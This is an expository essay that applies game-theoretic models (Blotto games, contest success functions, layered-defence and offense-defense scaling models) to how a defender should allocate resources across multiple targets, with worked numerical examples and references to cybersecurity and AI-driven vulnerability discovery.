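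Infrastructure often falls between the case where losses simply add up and the case where one loss is fatal. Arce and colleagues contrast their approach with models in which a damaged system keeps running at reduced capacity. Attacks on Nigerian pipelines, for example, cut oil production without ending it. The defender of such a system has to decide what each combination of surviving targets is worth. *Systems defense games* (Shubik and Weber, 1981) adds this to the Blotto game by assigning a value to every possible set of surviving targets. A second power line may then be worth little while the first is working and a great deal once the first has failed. This approach requires many values, since a network of only twenty targets has more than a million possible sets of survivors.

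## What changes if the larger force does not always win?

When luck affects the outcome at each target, no resource advantage can rule out a breach. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources can hold ten targets for certain in an auction contest. In a lottery contest, the same defender has only a 39% chance of holding all ten, and would need about 195 times the attacker's resources to raise that to 95%. Luck matters much less when losses add up across targets, because the average loss is less than twice what it would be in an auction contest. The defender also no longer needs to randomise.

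### The exponent r

Lottery and auction contests are both cases of one formula. If the defender commits $x_D$ units to a target and the attacker commits $x_A$, the defender holds it with probability

$$\frac{x_D^r}{x_D^r+x_A^r}.$$

The exponent r is positive. Setting r = 1 gives the lottery contest, and the formula approaches the auction contest as r goes to infinity. Economists call the formula the Tullock contest success function, and Paarporn and Marden trace it to research on rent-seeking, which is spending to win favours such as a government licence.

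*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) describes r as inversely related to noise in the outcome, so a higher r means that extra force leads to a win more reliably. Doubling one side's force multiplies its odds of winning by $2^r$. If doubling the guards at a warehouse raises the odds of stopping a robbery from 1:1 to 2:1, r is 1; if it raises them to 4:1, r is 2.

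### Additive losses

The lottery version of the Blotto game comes from advertising. Friedman (1958), in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, studied how companies should divide their advertising among areas and media. In a lottery contest with fixed budgets, both companies should divide their money in proportion to each market's value. Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, credits this result to Friedman and extends it to other values of r up to 1.

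In the earlier example, the defender has 400 units, the attacker has 100, and there are ten equally valuable targets. The defender posts 40 units at each target. If the attacker sends 10 to each, it wins each with probability 10/50, or two targets on average. If it sends 50 units to each of two targets, it wins only 1.1 on average, and if it sends all 100 to one target, it wins 0.7. Each additional unit at a target raises the chance of winning by less than the one before, so the attacker does best by spreading its units evenly, and so does the defender. Neither side gains by changing its allocation, even if it knows the other's.

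When values differ, an extra attacking unit at a target worth V adds about

$$V\times\frac{x_D}{(x_D+x_A)^2}$$

to the attacker's expected winnings. Suppose one target is worth twice as much as another and both sides send twice as much there. The top of the expression is then four times as large, and so is the bottom. An extra unit is worth the same at both targets, so the attacker has no reason to move any. The defender's calculation is the same with the roles reversed.

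The defender loses an average of 1/(R + 1) of the total value, however many targets there are. At R = 4 that is 20%, compared with 12.5% in an auction contest, and at R = 10 it is 9.1% compared with 5%. Lower values of r make a resource advantage less useful. With r = 0.5 and R = 4, the defender loses a third.

Robson also allows one side to have a built-in advantage at some targets. Suppose two targets are equally valuable, the budgets are equal, and the terrain at the first target makes each defending unit count as three. Both sides send three-sevenths of their forces to the first target and four-sevenths to the second, because an extra unit changes the chance of winning less where one side is already likely to win.

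### When a fixed allocation stops working

An equilibrium in fixed allocations exists for any budgets and values if r is at most 1 at every target, according to *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game*. The paper also gives examples with no such equilibrium even though r is above 1 at only one target.

Randomising doesn't always become necessary as soon as r passes 1, though. When r is above 1, the attacker gets the most wins per unit by sending $(r-1)^{1/r}$ times the defender's force to a target. If its budget is too small to do that everywhere, it may do better by attacking fewer targets. With many equally valuable targets, the even split remains an equilibrium as long as

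$$r\leq 1+\frac{1}{R^r}.$$

With equal budgets, this allows any r up to 2. The limit falls to about 1.19 at R = 4 and about 1.08 at R = 10, so a weaker attacker has reason to start concentrating its forces at a lower r.

In the ten-target example with r = 2, an attacker wins 0.6 targets on average by sending 10 units to each target, but 1.2 by sending 50 units to each of two targets. The attacker now has to hide which two it chose, because a defender who knew would move its forces there.

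Kovenock and colleagues note that when two sides contest a single target and both pay for the force they send, any r above 2 gives the same expected payoffs as an auction contest. So the auction model can be a good guide even where luck plays some part. Less is known about unequal sides fighting over several targets. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric* (2026) calls these contests "understudied", and its own model limits r to 1 or less.

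The need to randomise also depends on the players' goals. *Multi-battle contests over complementary battlefields* (Stephenson, 2024) studies players who divide each prize between them and need some of every prize, as an army may need control of both the air and the ground. If a large share of one prize can't easily make up for a small share of another, dividing forces in proportion to value is an equilibrium at any r. A player who concentrated on a few prizes would get almost nothing of the others, which they also need.

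### When one loss is fatal

Now suppose all ten targets are essential. The defender has 1,000 units against the attacker's 100 and posts 100 at each target. In a lottery contest, an attacker who sends 10 units everywhere has a one-in-eleven chance at each target. If luck at each target is independent, the defender holds all ten with probability $(10/11)^{10}$, or about 39%. In general, with both budgets spread evenly, the probability is

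$$\left(\frac{R}{R+1}\right)^n.$$

Neither side can improve on the even split, so this is also the best chance the defender can guarantee. To have a 95% chance of holding every target, the defender needs R of about 195 with ten targets and about 1,950 with a hundred. Showing the attacker how strong the defences are would not prevent an attack. *On the impossibility of deterrence in sequential Colonel Blotto games* (Hausken, 2012) finds that a player with fixed resources who moves second is never deterred under this kind of rule.

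An attacker that concentrates its force does somewhat worse. If it sends all 100 units to one of the ten targets, it meets 100 defending units and has a 50% chance of a breach, compared with 61% for the even attack. Splitting its force between two targets gives it a 56% chance. The difference almost disappears when the defender is much stronger. At R = 195, the breach probability is 4.9% if the attacker strikes one target and 5.0% if it strikes all ten.

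Spreading out helps the attacker because chance decides each contest independently. If a single random draw decided all ten contests, the even attack would breach the defence only 9% of the time, and the attacker would do better to send everything to one target. In Kovenock and Roberson's auction model, the defender can link the targets in a similar way by posting the same random amount at each, which is why the attacker there strikes only one. In a lottery contest, the outcomes remain independent even if the defender posts equal forces at every target.

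Luck can also help a weak defender. With three essential targets and equal budgets, a breach is certain in an auction contest, but in a lottery contest the defender has a one-in-eight chance of holding all three.

The table shows how the required advantage depends on r, for ten essential targets and a defender who spreads its forces evenly.

| r | Chance that 60 units hold a target against 30 | Attacker's best response to the even defence | R needed for a 95% chance of holding all ten |
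|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5 | 59% | Strike all ten | about 37,800 |
| 1 | 67% | Strike all ten | 195 |
| 2 | 80% | Strike one | 44 |
| 5 | 97% | Strike one | 18 |
| Infinite | 100% | No attack succeeds | 10 |

The required R grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets when r is 1 or more, and faster when r is below 1. At r = 0.5, ten times as many targets require about a hundred times the advantage, and a hundred targets require an R of nearly four million. A defender in that position can't realistically expect to hold every target by committing more resources than the attacker.

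### Clark and Konrad's theorem

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, solved the weakest-link lottery game for players who choose how much to spend. As in Kovenock and Roberson's model, success is worth $v_A$ to the attacker and $v_D$ to the defender. The threshold, which again compares stakes and not budgets, is

$$v_D=(n-1)\,v_A.$$

At or above the threshold, both sides use fixed allocations, and the amounts they send to each target are

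$$x_A=\frac{v_A^2\,v_D^n}{(v_A+v_D)^{n+1}},\qquad x_D=\frac{v_A\,v_D^{n+1}}{(v_A+v_D)^{n+1}}.$$

Dividing one by the other shows that the defender outspends the attacker by the ratio of their values. It therefore holds everything with probability

$$\left(\frac{v_D}{v_A+v_D}\right)^n,$$

which is the fixed-budget formula with the value ratio in place of R.

Suppose there are ten targets, $v_A$ is 100 and $v_D$ is 10,000. In the lottery version, the defender posts about 90 units at each target, the attacker sends about 0.9 to each, and the breach probability is 9.5%. In the auction version, the defender uses 500 units on average instead of about 900, and the breach probability is 5%. To reach 5% in the lottery version, $v_D/v_A$ would have to be 195 instead of 100.

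The threshold is the point where defending stops being worth the cost. The defender's total spending, as a share of its expected winnings, is

$$\frac{n\,v_A}{v_A+v_D}.$$

With ten targets and a value ratio of 9, that share is 100%, so the defender only breaks even. The defender has about a 35% chance of holding all ten.

Below the threshold, the defender randomises between defending every target equally and leaving them all empty, which Clark and Konrad call surrender. The probability that it defends is $v_D/((n-1)v_A)$. With ten targets and $v_D/v_A = 4.5$, it surrenders half the time. When it does fight, it posts nine times the attacker's force at each target and holds them all 35% of the time, so its overall chance of holding every target is about 17%. It can't surrender every time, because the attacker would then send almost nothing and the defender could hold every target with little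 force. The attacker never randomises and sends the same amount to every target. Kovenock and colleagues later proved that this equilibrium is unique.

Clark and Konrad found that even when the defender has an advantage at each target, its expected payoff is still zero if there are enough targets. If each defending unit counts as two, for example, the threshold falls by half, to a value ratio of (n − 1)/2, but it still rises with each added target.

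### Attacking one target at a time

Clark and Konrad assume that the attacker strikes every target at once. Baba's *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games* (2012) argues that an attacker free to choose would strike the targets in sequence, so the game Clark and Konrad solved would never be played.

A case with two targets shows why an attacker might prefer to strike in sequence. Suppose each side values success at 100. If the attacker strikes both targets at once, the defender holds both 25% of the time, and the attacker's expected gain after costs is 50. If it strikes in sequence, it can stop after a success and save the cost of the second attack. The defender also has less reason to fight hard for the first target, because holding it only leads to a second battle, from which each side expects to gain 25. At the first target, the defender is therefore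 fighting for 25 and the attacker for 75, the difference between winning 100 now and expecting 25 from a second battle. The defender holds the first target 25% of the time and, if it does, holds the second 50% of the time, so it holds both 12.5% of the time. The attacker's expected gain rises from 50 to 67.

In *Fight or Flight?*, Deck and Sheremeta (2012) solve an auction version, which they call the "game of siege", by working backwards from the last battle. Each battle still to come reduces the value of surviving the current one by $v_A$. If $v_D$ is at most (n − 1) times $v_A$, surviving the first battle is worth nothing, and the defender gives up immediately.

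In one example with three successive battles, the attacker values success at 50 and the defender values it at 150. Winning the first battle is worth 50 to the defender, the second 100 and the third 150. The defender's chances of winning them are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, so it wins all three 31% of the time, compared with 50% if the attacks came at once. The attacks also grow weaker, from an average of 25 units in the first battle to about 8 in the third, because the defender has more to lose as the end approaches. With a fourth battle, the defender surrenders at the start, although it would have a 37.5% chance of holding out against four simultaneous attacks.

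Whether attacks come in sequence or all at once matters much less to a defender with far more at stake. With ten targets and a value ratio of 100, the breach probability in the auction version is about 5.1% for sequential attacks and 5% for simultaneous ones. Deck and Sheremeta note that Levitin and Hausken had studied sequential attacks in lottery contests but had to rely mostly on numerical simulations.

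Baba's objection also depends on the attacker saving money when it stops, which an attacker with a fixed budget can't do. If both sides divide fixed budgets among successive lottery contests, the even split is still an equilibrium, and the defender still holds everything with probability $(R/(R+1))^n$. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (2020) finds a similar equilibrium, in which the players' remaining budgets stay in the same proportion from battle to battle. In *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* (Klumpp and Konrad, 2018), players who need to win a majority spend the same amount on each battle until one of them has won. An attacker who pays for each attempt, such as a gang hiring people for each robbery, therefore has more to gain from striking in sequence than one whose forces have no other use.

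### Which rule fits which contest?

Paarporn and Marden think the lottery contest is well suited to market competition and cybersecurity investment, where more spending brings steady but shrinking gains. Advertising fits this model because a company with a slightly smaller budget still wins many customers. The clearest example of an auction contest is a sealed-bid auction.

Neither rule describes every target well, because at any value of r an undefended target falls to the smallest attack. That may be true of an unlocked car, but a bank vault is hard to open even when unguarded.

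One organisation can also face both kinds of contest. Fraudulent emails to its staff are closer to a lottery, since even well-trained people occasionally click a bad link and each email gives the attacker another chance. An attack on a known software flaw is closer to an auction. It usually works if the organisation hasn't installed the fix and fails if it has, however many times the attacker tries.

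## Do layers and larger budgets on both sides help the defender?

Independent layers of defence can make up for a very large increase in attacks. If each layer fails 43% of the time, about eight more layers at each target are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. Larger budgets on both sides can also favour the defender. This can't happen in a Blotto game with fixed budgets, because only the ratio of the budgets matters there. Both results depend on strong assumptions. Layers help much less if they tend to fail together, and growing budgets can favour the attacker if each defence can stop only one attack.

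### Attacks that must pass every layer

In the games so far, a single contest decides each target. But many real targets have several defences, one behind another, which security engineers call defence in depth. For example, an intruder in a company's network may have to get past a firewall, a password, antivirus software and limits on what each account can do.

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks how well layered defence would work if AI let attackers launch far more attacks, each different from the others. A computer worm already makes huge numbers of attempts, but they are all alike, so a defence that stops one usually stops them all.

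In Lohn's "blockade" model, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every layer. Suppose a target has $k$ layers, and each fails against any given attempt with probability $p$, independently of the others. A single attempt then gets through with probability $p^k$. If attackers make $a$ independent attempts, the breach probability is

$$1-(1-p^k)^a\approx a\,p^k,$$

where the approximation works as long as the result is small.

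One of Lohn's examples has ten layers that each fail 43% of the time. About one attempt in 4,600 gets through all ten, so the chance of a breach in five attempts is roughly 0.1%. Each added layer lets the defender face 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk. About eight more layers offset a thousandfold increase in attempts, and about sixteen offset a millionfold one.

Stronger layers also help the defender. Halving the failure rate of all ten has the same effect as dividing the number of attempts by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Better attack methods compound across layers in the same way. If they raise each layer's failure rate from 43% to 60%, ten layers let through one attempt in 165.

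In the blockade model, the attacker gains little from more attempts alone because it can't combine them. Each attempt faces every layer at full strength, whereas in a Blotto game, a hundred units sent together overwhelm a guard of fifty.

### Layers that buy time

A layer can also help if it only slows the attacker down. In Lohn's "delay" model, the attacker eventually breaks every layer, but each one takes time τ, during which the defender detects intruders at rate λ. The attacker gets past one layer undetected with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, and past all $k$ layers with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau k}$. The breach probability is therefore the same as in the blockade model, with $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ in place of $p$.

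If λτ is 1, so that breaking a layer takes as long as detection does on average, the attacker gets past each layer 37% of the time. To keep the breach probability to 0.1%, the defender needs 21 layers against a million attempts and 35 against a trillion.

If AI makes both sides twice as fast, λτ stays the same, but attackers can make twice as many attempts in a year, and one more layer is enough to compensate. If only the attackers become twice as fast, λτ falls by half and the defender needs 42 layers instead of 21, even before counting the extra attempts. The defender has some control over the pace. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn gives the examples of locking an account after too many wrong passwords and delaying large file transfers until a person approves them, which reduces productivity somewhat.

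*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) presents an older, less encouraging model, in which a defender repairs layers while attackers keep breaking them. If one attacker breaks a layer every day and the defender takes ten days to find and repair each one, the number of broken layers levels off at ten. With a hundred such attackers, it levels off at a thousand. The defender then needs layers in proportion to the number of attackers, because every attacker benefits from the layers the others broke.

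### Attackers who learn

An attacker who has found a way past a layer can probably use it again. In Lohn's third model, each attempt at an unbroken layer succeeds with probability $p$, and the layer then stays broken for that attacker. The attacker fails an average of $(1-p)/p$ times before breaking a layer, and each failure gives the defender a chance $d$ of detecting the intrusion, expelling the attacker and repairing everything. For $a$ attackers, Lohn gives the breach probability as

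$$1-\left[1-(1-d)^{k(1-p)/p}\right]^a.$$

Lohn applies the formula to 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with $p$ and $d$ both at 5%. An average attacker fails 19 times at each layer, or 285 times in all, and has about a one-in-2.2-million chance of escaping detection every time. The formula therefore gives a probability of just under 5% that at least one of the 100,000 gets through.

That figure is much too low, because the formula treats every attacker as average. Some attackers are lucky and break a layer after only a few tries, which makes them the most likely to escape detection. On any attempt, breaking the layer and alerting the defender are about equally likely, so an attacker has a 51% chance of passing each layer undetected. About one attacker in 22,000 passes all 15, so four or five of the 100,000 succeed on average, and the breach probability is about 99%. The defender needs 22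 layers to bring it below 5%.

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after this correction, because each added layer still lets the defender face about twice as many attackers. However, the correction changes which improvement helps the defender most. In Lohn's formula, doubling the number of layers, doubling the detection rate and halving $p$ all help about equally. In the exact calculation, doubling the layers to 30 cuts the breach probability to 0.02%, while either of the other changes leaves it at about 1%.

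The model also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn. Lohn reasons that they would worry about defenders listening in. A single organisation running thousands of AI agents would have much less reason to keep them from sharing.

### Layers at many targets

Lohn's models cover one target, but the blockade model extends easily to a weakest-link defence of $n$ targets. If each target faces $a$ attempts, the overall breach probability is about $n\,a\,p^k$. To hold it to a small level $L$, the defender needs

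$$k\approx\frac{\ln(na/L)}{\ln(1/p)}$$

layers at each target. The table shows the result for layers that fail 43% of the time, 1,000 attempts at each target and an overall breach probability of at most 5%.

| Targets | Total attempts | Layers per target | Total layers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 18 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

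The number of layers per target grows with the logarithm of $n$, so the total cost grows slightly faster than $n$. If the attackers can make only 1,000 attempts in total, 12 layers per target are enough for any number of targets, because each attempt has the same chance of success at any target. Twelve layers are also enough when losses add up, even if the attackers make 1,000 attempts at every target. Each target has less than a 5% chance of falling, so the average share lost is below 5%.

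Even with layers, the defender therefore still has to pay to protect every target separately, but the attacker's budget matters much less. Suppose a layer costs as much as 100 attempts. To protect a single target against 1,000 attempts, the defender needs 12 layers and a resource ratio of 1.2, while against a million attempts it needs 20 layers and a ratio of only 0.002. In an auction contest, by contrast, an attacker with a thousand times the budget forces the defender to spend a thousand times as much.

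This assumes that the defender can keep adding layers at the same price. In practice, there may not be twenty different ways to protect a water plant's control system. Lohn also notes that each layer may slow the system down or annoy the people who use it.

### When layers fail together

The most serious objection to these results is that layers are seldom independent. They may run on the same operating system or depend on the same administrator, and an attacker skilled enough to beat one is more likely to beat the next.

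Lohn's 2019 paper represents this with a dependence factor $f$, which changes the chance that an attempt gets through $k$ layers from $p^k$ to $f^{k-1}p^k$. If $p$ is still 43% and $f$ is 1.5, each further layer fails 64.5% of the time once the first has failed. Ten layers then let through one attempt in 120 instead of one in 4,600. To offset a thousandfold increase in attempts, the defender needs about 16 more layers instead of eight. If $f$ reaches 2.33, every layer fails whenever the first one does, so extra layers add no protection.

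Even this may be too optimistic, because it implies that for any $f$ below 2.33 the risk still shrinks towards zero as the defender adds layers. If a single weakness opens every layer, the risk can't fall below the chance that an attacker exploits it. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 obtains an administrator's password that opens every layer. Then 1,000 attempts have at least a 9.5% chance of a breach, and 10,000 have at least a 63% chance, however many of these layers there are. To reduce the risk further, the defender has to fix the weakness itself or add a layer that the password doesn't open.

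Web browsers show how hard it is to keep layers independent. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox runs each website in a "sandbox", a separate process with restricted access to the computer, and attackers try to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. Although the two layers are different software, a tool that gets better at finding flaws probably weakens both at once.

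Similarity among attacks has the opposite effect. Against ten independent layers that each fail 43% of the time, 1,000 different attempts have a 19% chance of a breach. A thousand copies of the same attempt have a 0.02% chance, because they all succeed or all fail. In 2019, Lohn saw this as good news for defenders because hackers form close communities, so their attacks are likely to be similar. The 2026 paper considers what happens if AI removes that advantage.

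### When both armies grow

In the earlier ten-target auction contest, doubling both sides' forces would leave the average loss at 12.5%. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, however, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that in many real conflicts, increasing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models is a ground invasion in which an army can attack at any of ten points along a border, and at most 100 units can fight effectively at each point. The attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets, so it needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker sends 100 units to each of as many points as it can. With equal forces on both sides, the results are as follows.

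| Units on each side | Attacking units that break through |
|---:|---:|
| 50 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 |
| 200 | 120 |
| 300 | 120 |
| 400 | 80 |
| 500 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have 200 units each, the attacker sends 100 to each of two points, meets 20 defenders at each, and gets 60 units through at both. When they have 500 each, the defender has 50 units at every point, and the attacker can't fit enough units into any one point to break through.

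Beyond that level, the resource ratio no longer matters. An attacker with 5,000 units would do no better against 500 defenders, because only 100 can fight at each point, a limit the Blotto game doesn't have. The number of defenders needed is still proportional to the number of points, but not to the size of the attacking army. But the model covers only one round of fighting, and an attacker with 5,000 units might win by sending one wave after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected the general pattern to hold over several rounds but hadn't studied this in depth.

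Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940 by going through Belgium. Cost was apparently one reason France hadn't extended the line. They think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

### When both sides search for software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has $V$ flaws, the attacker finds $A$ of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes $D$. The attacker's expected number of zero days is

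$$A\left(1-\frac{D}{V}\right).$$

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker has nine zero days on average. That average rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

A resource advantage for the defender lowers the peak in zero days but doesn't remove it. A defender who finds flaws four times as fast as the attacker faces at most 6.25 zero days on average. If the attacker is at most twice as fast as the defender, the average number of zero days rises until the defender has found half the flaws and then falls. If the attacker is more than twice as fast, it finds every flaw before the defender has found half, and the number falls from then on. In a weakest-link defence, one zero day may be all the attacker needs, so getting past the peak isn't enough. With equal effort, the defender has to find 99 of the 100 flaws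 to bring the average below one.

The defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might increase this overlap, and there are signs that they have. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for Linux, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that different people were now reporting the same flaw every day, which "never happened before". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. But these people were reporting flaws to get them fixed, and an attacker with a different tool might find different flaws.

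### Is the supply of flaws finite?

The model also assumes that a program has a fixed number of flaws and that no new ones appear. Mozilla took a similar view of Firefox in April 2026, after fixing 271 flaws that an AI model had found. It wrote that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all.

Firefox still had undiscovered flaws in the autumn. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, according to TechRadar, and 167 in a single October release, according to Arghire (2026), *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. In November, an OpenAI model found 81 more unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*. These findings don't prove that the supply of flaws is endless, because newer tools can find old flaws that earlier ones missed, and programmers keep changing the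 code.

The defender has to find flaws faster than programmers add them. Suppose a program gains 20 flaws a month and the defender finds half of all those present each month. The number left at the end of each month settles at 20. To keep it below one, the defender would have to find more than 95% every month. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand. If that happens, the difficulty of finding flaws might grow as fast as the tools improve.

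Defenders also need time to fix a flaw everywhere after it is found. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues, 2026) showed that an AI model could work out how to attack Firefox from fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay, so it makes the later, defensive phase look easier to reach than it is.

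The overall figures suggest that software defence hasn't reached that phase. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) puts the number of published flaws at about 100,000 by mid-November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. This is loose evidence, because the model concerns flaws that the defender doesn't know about, whereas these flaws are published.

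### Defences that stop only one attack

Growing budgets on both sides don't always end up helping the defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, the balance shifts towards defence because a fully defended point is safe and the defender can eventually afford to defend every point fully. They doubt that a warship could fully defend itself against missiles, because its interceptors would start to get in one another's way.

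Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at every missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying its target. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so an attack of 10 missiles scores 2.5 hits. If both sides fire ten times as many, the attack scores 25 hits. To hold the larger attack to 2.5 hits, the ship would need more than five interceptors per missile, or over 530 in all, compared with the 20 it fired against the smaller attack.

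Interceptors work like layers, since a missile has to get past every one that the ship fires at it. But each interceptor is gone after one use, while a firewall can check a million attempts as reliably as ten. Some layers of computer security also have limited capacity. An analyst who can investigate fifty alerts a day may catch most intruders when there are forty alerts, but will miss most of them when there are four thousand. For a layer like that, $p$ rises with the number of attempts, and the defender has to hire more analysts as attacks increase.

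## Where should defence go when targets differ in value?

When the total loss is the sum of the losses at each target and neither side can see the other's allocation, the defender should divide its resources in proportion to the targets' values. Against an attacker who can see the defences and will strike only one target, the defender does better to concentrate on the most valuable targets and leave the least valuable ones undefended. Adding more low-value targets then doesn't increase the resources the defender needs.

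### Force in proportion to value

Suppose four targets are worth 100, 50, 10 and 1. In the General Lotto game, where budgets hold only on average, a defender with at least the attacker's resources should divide its budget in proportion to the targets' values, sending them an average of 62%, 31%, 6% and 0.6%. In Kovenock and Roberson's solution, the force sent to a target with a share s of the total value should be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2sD, where D is the defender's budget.

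Each attacking unit then gains the same amount wherever it goes. Up to the maximum force, a unit adds 1/(2sD) to the chance of winning the target, which is worth s times the total value V. The expected gain per unit is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2sD}\times sV=\frac{V}{2D}.$$

The defender still loses an average of 1/(2R) of the total value, as it does when all the targets are equal.

Every target is also equally likely to fall, whether it is worth 100 or 1. Attacks on valuable targets are larger but no more frequent.

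Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, proved the same result for fixed budgets if there are more than 2R targets of each value, which means at least nine of each at R = 4. Each side can then give every group of equally valuable targets a fixed amount, in proportion to the group's total value, and randomise only how that amount is split within the group. A country with one capital and one main port doesn't meet this condition, so the proportional rule is only a rough guide for it.

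### When the two sides want different things

A terrorist group may care more about a famous statue than a power station, while the defender cares far more about the power station. Kovenock and Roberson solve the General Lotto game for this case too. Each side divides what a target is worth to it by what one more unit of budget would be worth to it elsewhere. The side with the higher ratio fights as the stronger side at that target, even if its total budget is smaller.

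The value of an extra unit depends on how hard the opponent fights elsewhere, so the game can have several equilibria. In one of Kovenock and Roberson's examples, the players have equal budgets and agree on the value of a tenth of the targets. Of the remaining targets, half are worth nine times as much to the first player as to the second, and the other half are worth nine times as much to the second as to the first. The game has five equilibria. In the most balanced one, each player wins 82% of the total value by their own valuation. In the most lopsided ones, one player wins 93% and the other 54%.

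The lopsided outcomes sustain themselves because each player's spending reinforces the other's. The favoured player spends 67% of its budget on its opponent's favourite targets, so the opponent has to spend 97% of its own budget protecting them. That leaves the opponent almost nothing to threaten the favoured player with, so the favoured player spends only 16% on its own favourites. Kovenock and Roberson show that small changes to the budgets and values don't remove the extra equilibria.

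An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a result, because one side's gain isn't the other's loss. A defender who wants a guarantee can divide its forces in proportion to the value it places on each target. Its average loss is then at most 1/(2R) of the total value, whatever the attacker wants. In the example with equal budgets, this guarantees the defender half the value, a little less than it gets in the worst of the five equilibria.

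### An attacker who sees the defences

An attacker can see concrete barriers and security gates before choosing a target. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009), the defender allocates its resources first, and the attacker then chooses where to strike. Powell found that this game always has an equilibrium in fixed allocations, so the defender doesn't need to randomise.

Suppose the attacker can strike only one target, perhaps because an attempt uses up its resources or reveals the attacker. Target $i$ is worth $v_i$ to both sides, and spending $x_i$ to defend it reduces the chance of a breach to $e^{-x_i}$, so each unit spent removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The attacker strikes the target with the largest expected gain, $v_ie^{-x_i}$, and the defender tries to make that largest gain as small as possible.

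If one target offers the attacker more than every other, the defender should move some resources there from a defended target that offers less. It can keep improving its position this way until every defended target offers the attacker the same expected gain, g. A target worth less than g needs no defence, because the attacker would prefer to strike elsewhere even if success there were certain. The rule is therefore

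$$x_i=\ln\frac{v_i}{g}\ \text{ if } v_i>g,\qquad x_i=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

with g set so that the amounts add up to the budget.

Now suppose the defender has 3 units for targets worth 100, 50, 10 and 1. The first 0.69 units go to the most valuable target, which reduces the attacker's expected gain there to 50. The top two targets are then equally attractive, so the defender splits the remaining 2.31 units equally between them. The first target ends up with about 1.85 units and the second with 1.15. The attacker's expected gain from either is now 15.8, which is more than the third target is worth, so the defender leaves the other two undefended.

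The table compares this plan with two simpler ones.

| How the defender spends 3 units | Gain at 100 | Gain at 50 | Gain at 10 | Gain at 1 | Attacker's best gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equally | 47.2 | 23.6 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 47.2 |
| In proportion to value | 15.5 | 19.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 19.7 |
| Equalising the attacker's gain | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

The proportional plan puts about 0.2 units into targets that this attacker would never choose, and too little into the second target. Under the equalising rule, an attack has a 16% chance of breaching the first target, 32% for the second and 100% for the other two. The rule starts protecting the third target when the budget reaches 3.9 units, and the fourth when it reaches 10.8.

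Adding targets calls for more defence only if each is worth more than the attacker can already expect to gain. In this example, a thousand more targets worth 15 each would change nothing, since the attacker already expects 15.8 from the best one. A thousand more worth 20 each would need about 0.24 units of defence apiece, or 237 in all, to keep the attacker's expected gain at 15.8. But leaving low-value targets undefended depends on the attacker striking only once. An attacker who could hit two hundred undefended targets worth 15 each would do 3,000 worth of damage.

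### Equalise the attacker's gain or the defender's loss?

Powell shows that the defender should still equalise the attacker's expected gain across targets when the two sides value them differently. A lower expected gain for the attacker means a lower chance of a breach at whichever target it strikes, and so a lower loss for the defender.

Suppose the second target, worth 50 to the attacker, is worth 200 to the defender. With a budget of 3, the defender still spends about 1.85 units on the first target and 1.15 on the second. The attacker is indifferent between them, but the defender loses 15.8 on average if the first is attacked and 63 if the second is. In Powell's equilibrium, the attacker strikes the first target.

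An attacker who is indifferent between two targets has no obvious reason to choose the one whose loss would harm the defender less. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) solves this problem by having the defender add the smallest possible amount (a dollar, for US federal spending) to the target whose loss would do more harm, so that the attacker slightly prefers the other.

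A dollar is enough only if the defender knows the attacker's values exactly. If the attacker valued the second target at 51 instead of 50, it would strike there, and the defender's expected loss would be four times as high. A defender who is unsure of those values should spend much more on the target whose loss would harm it most.

### Unknown priorities and displaced attacks

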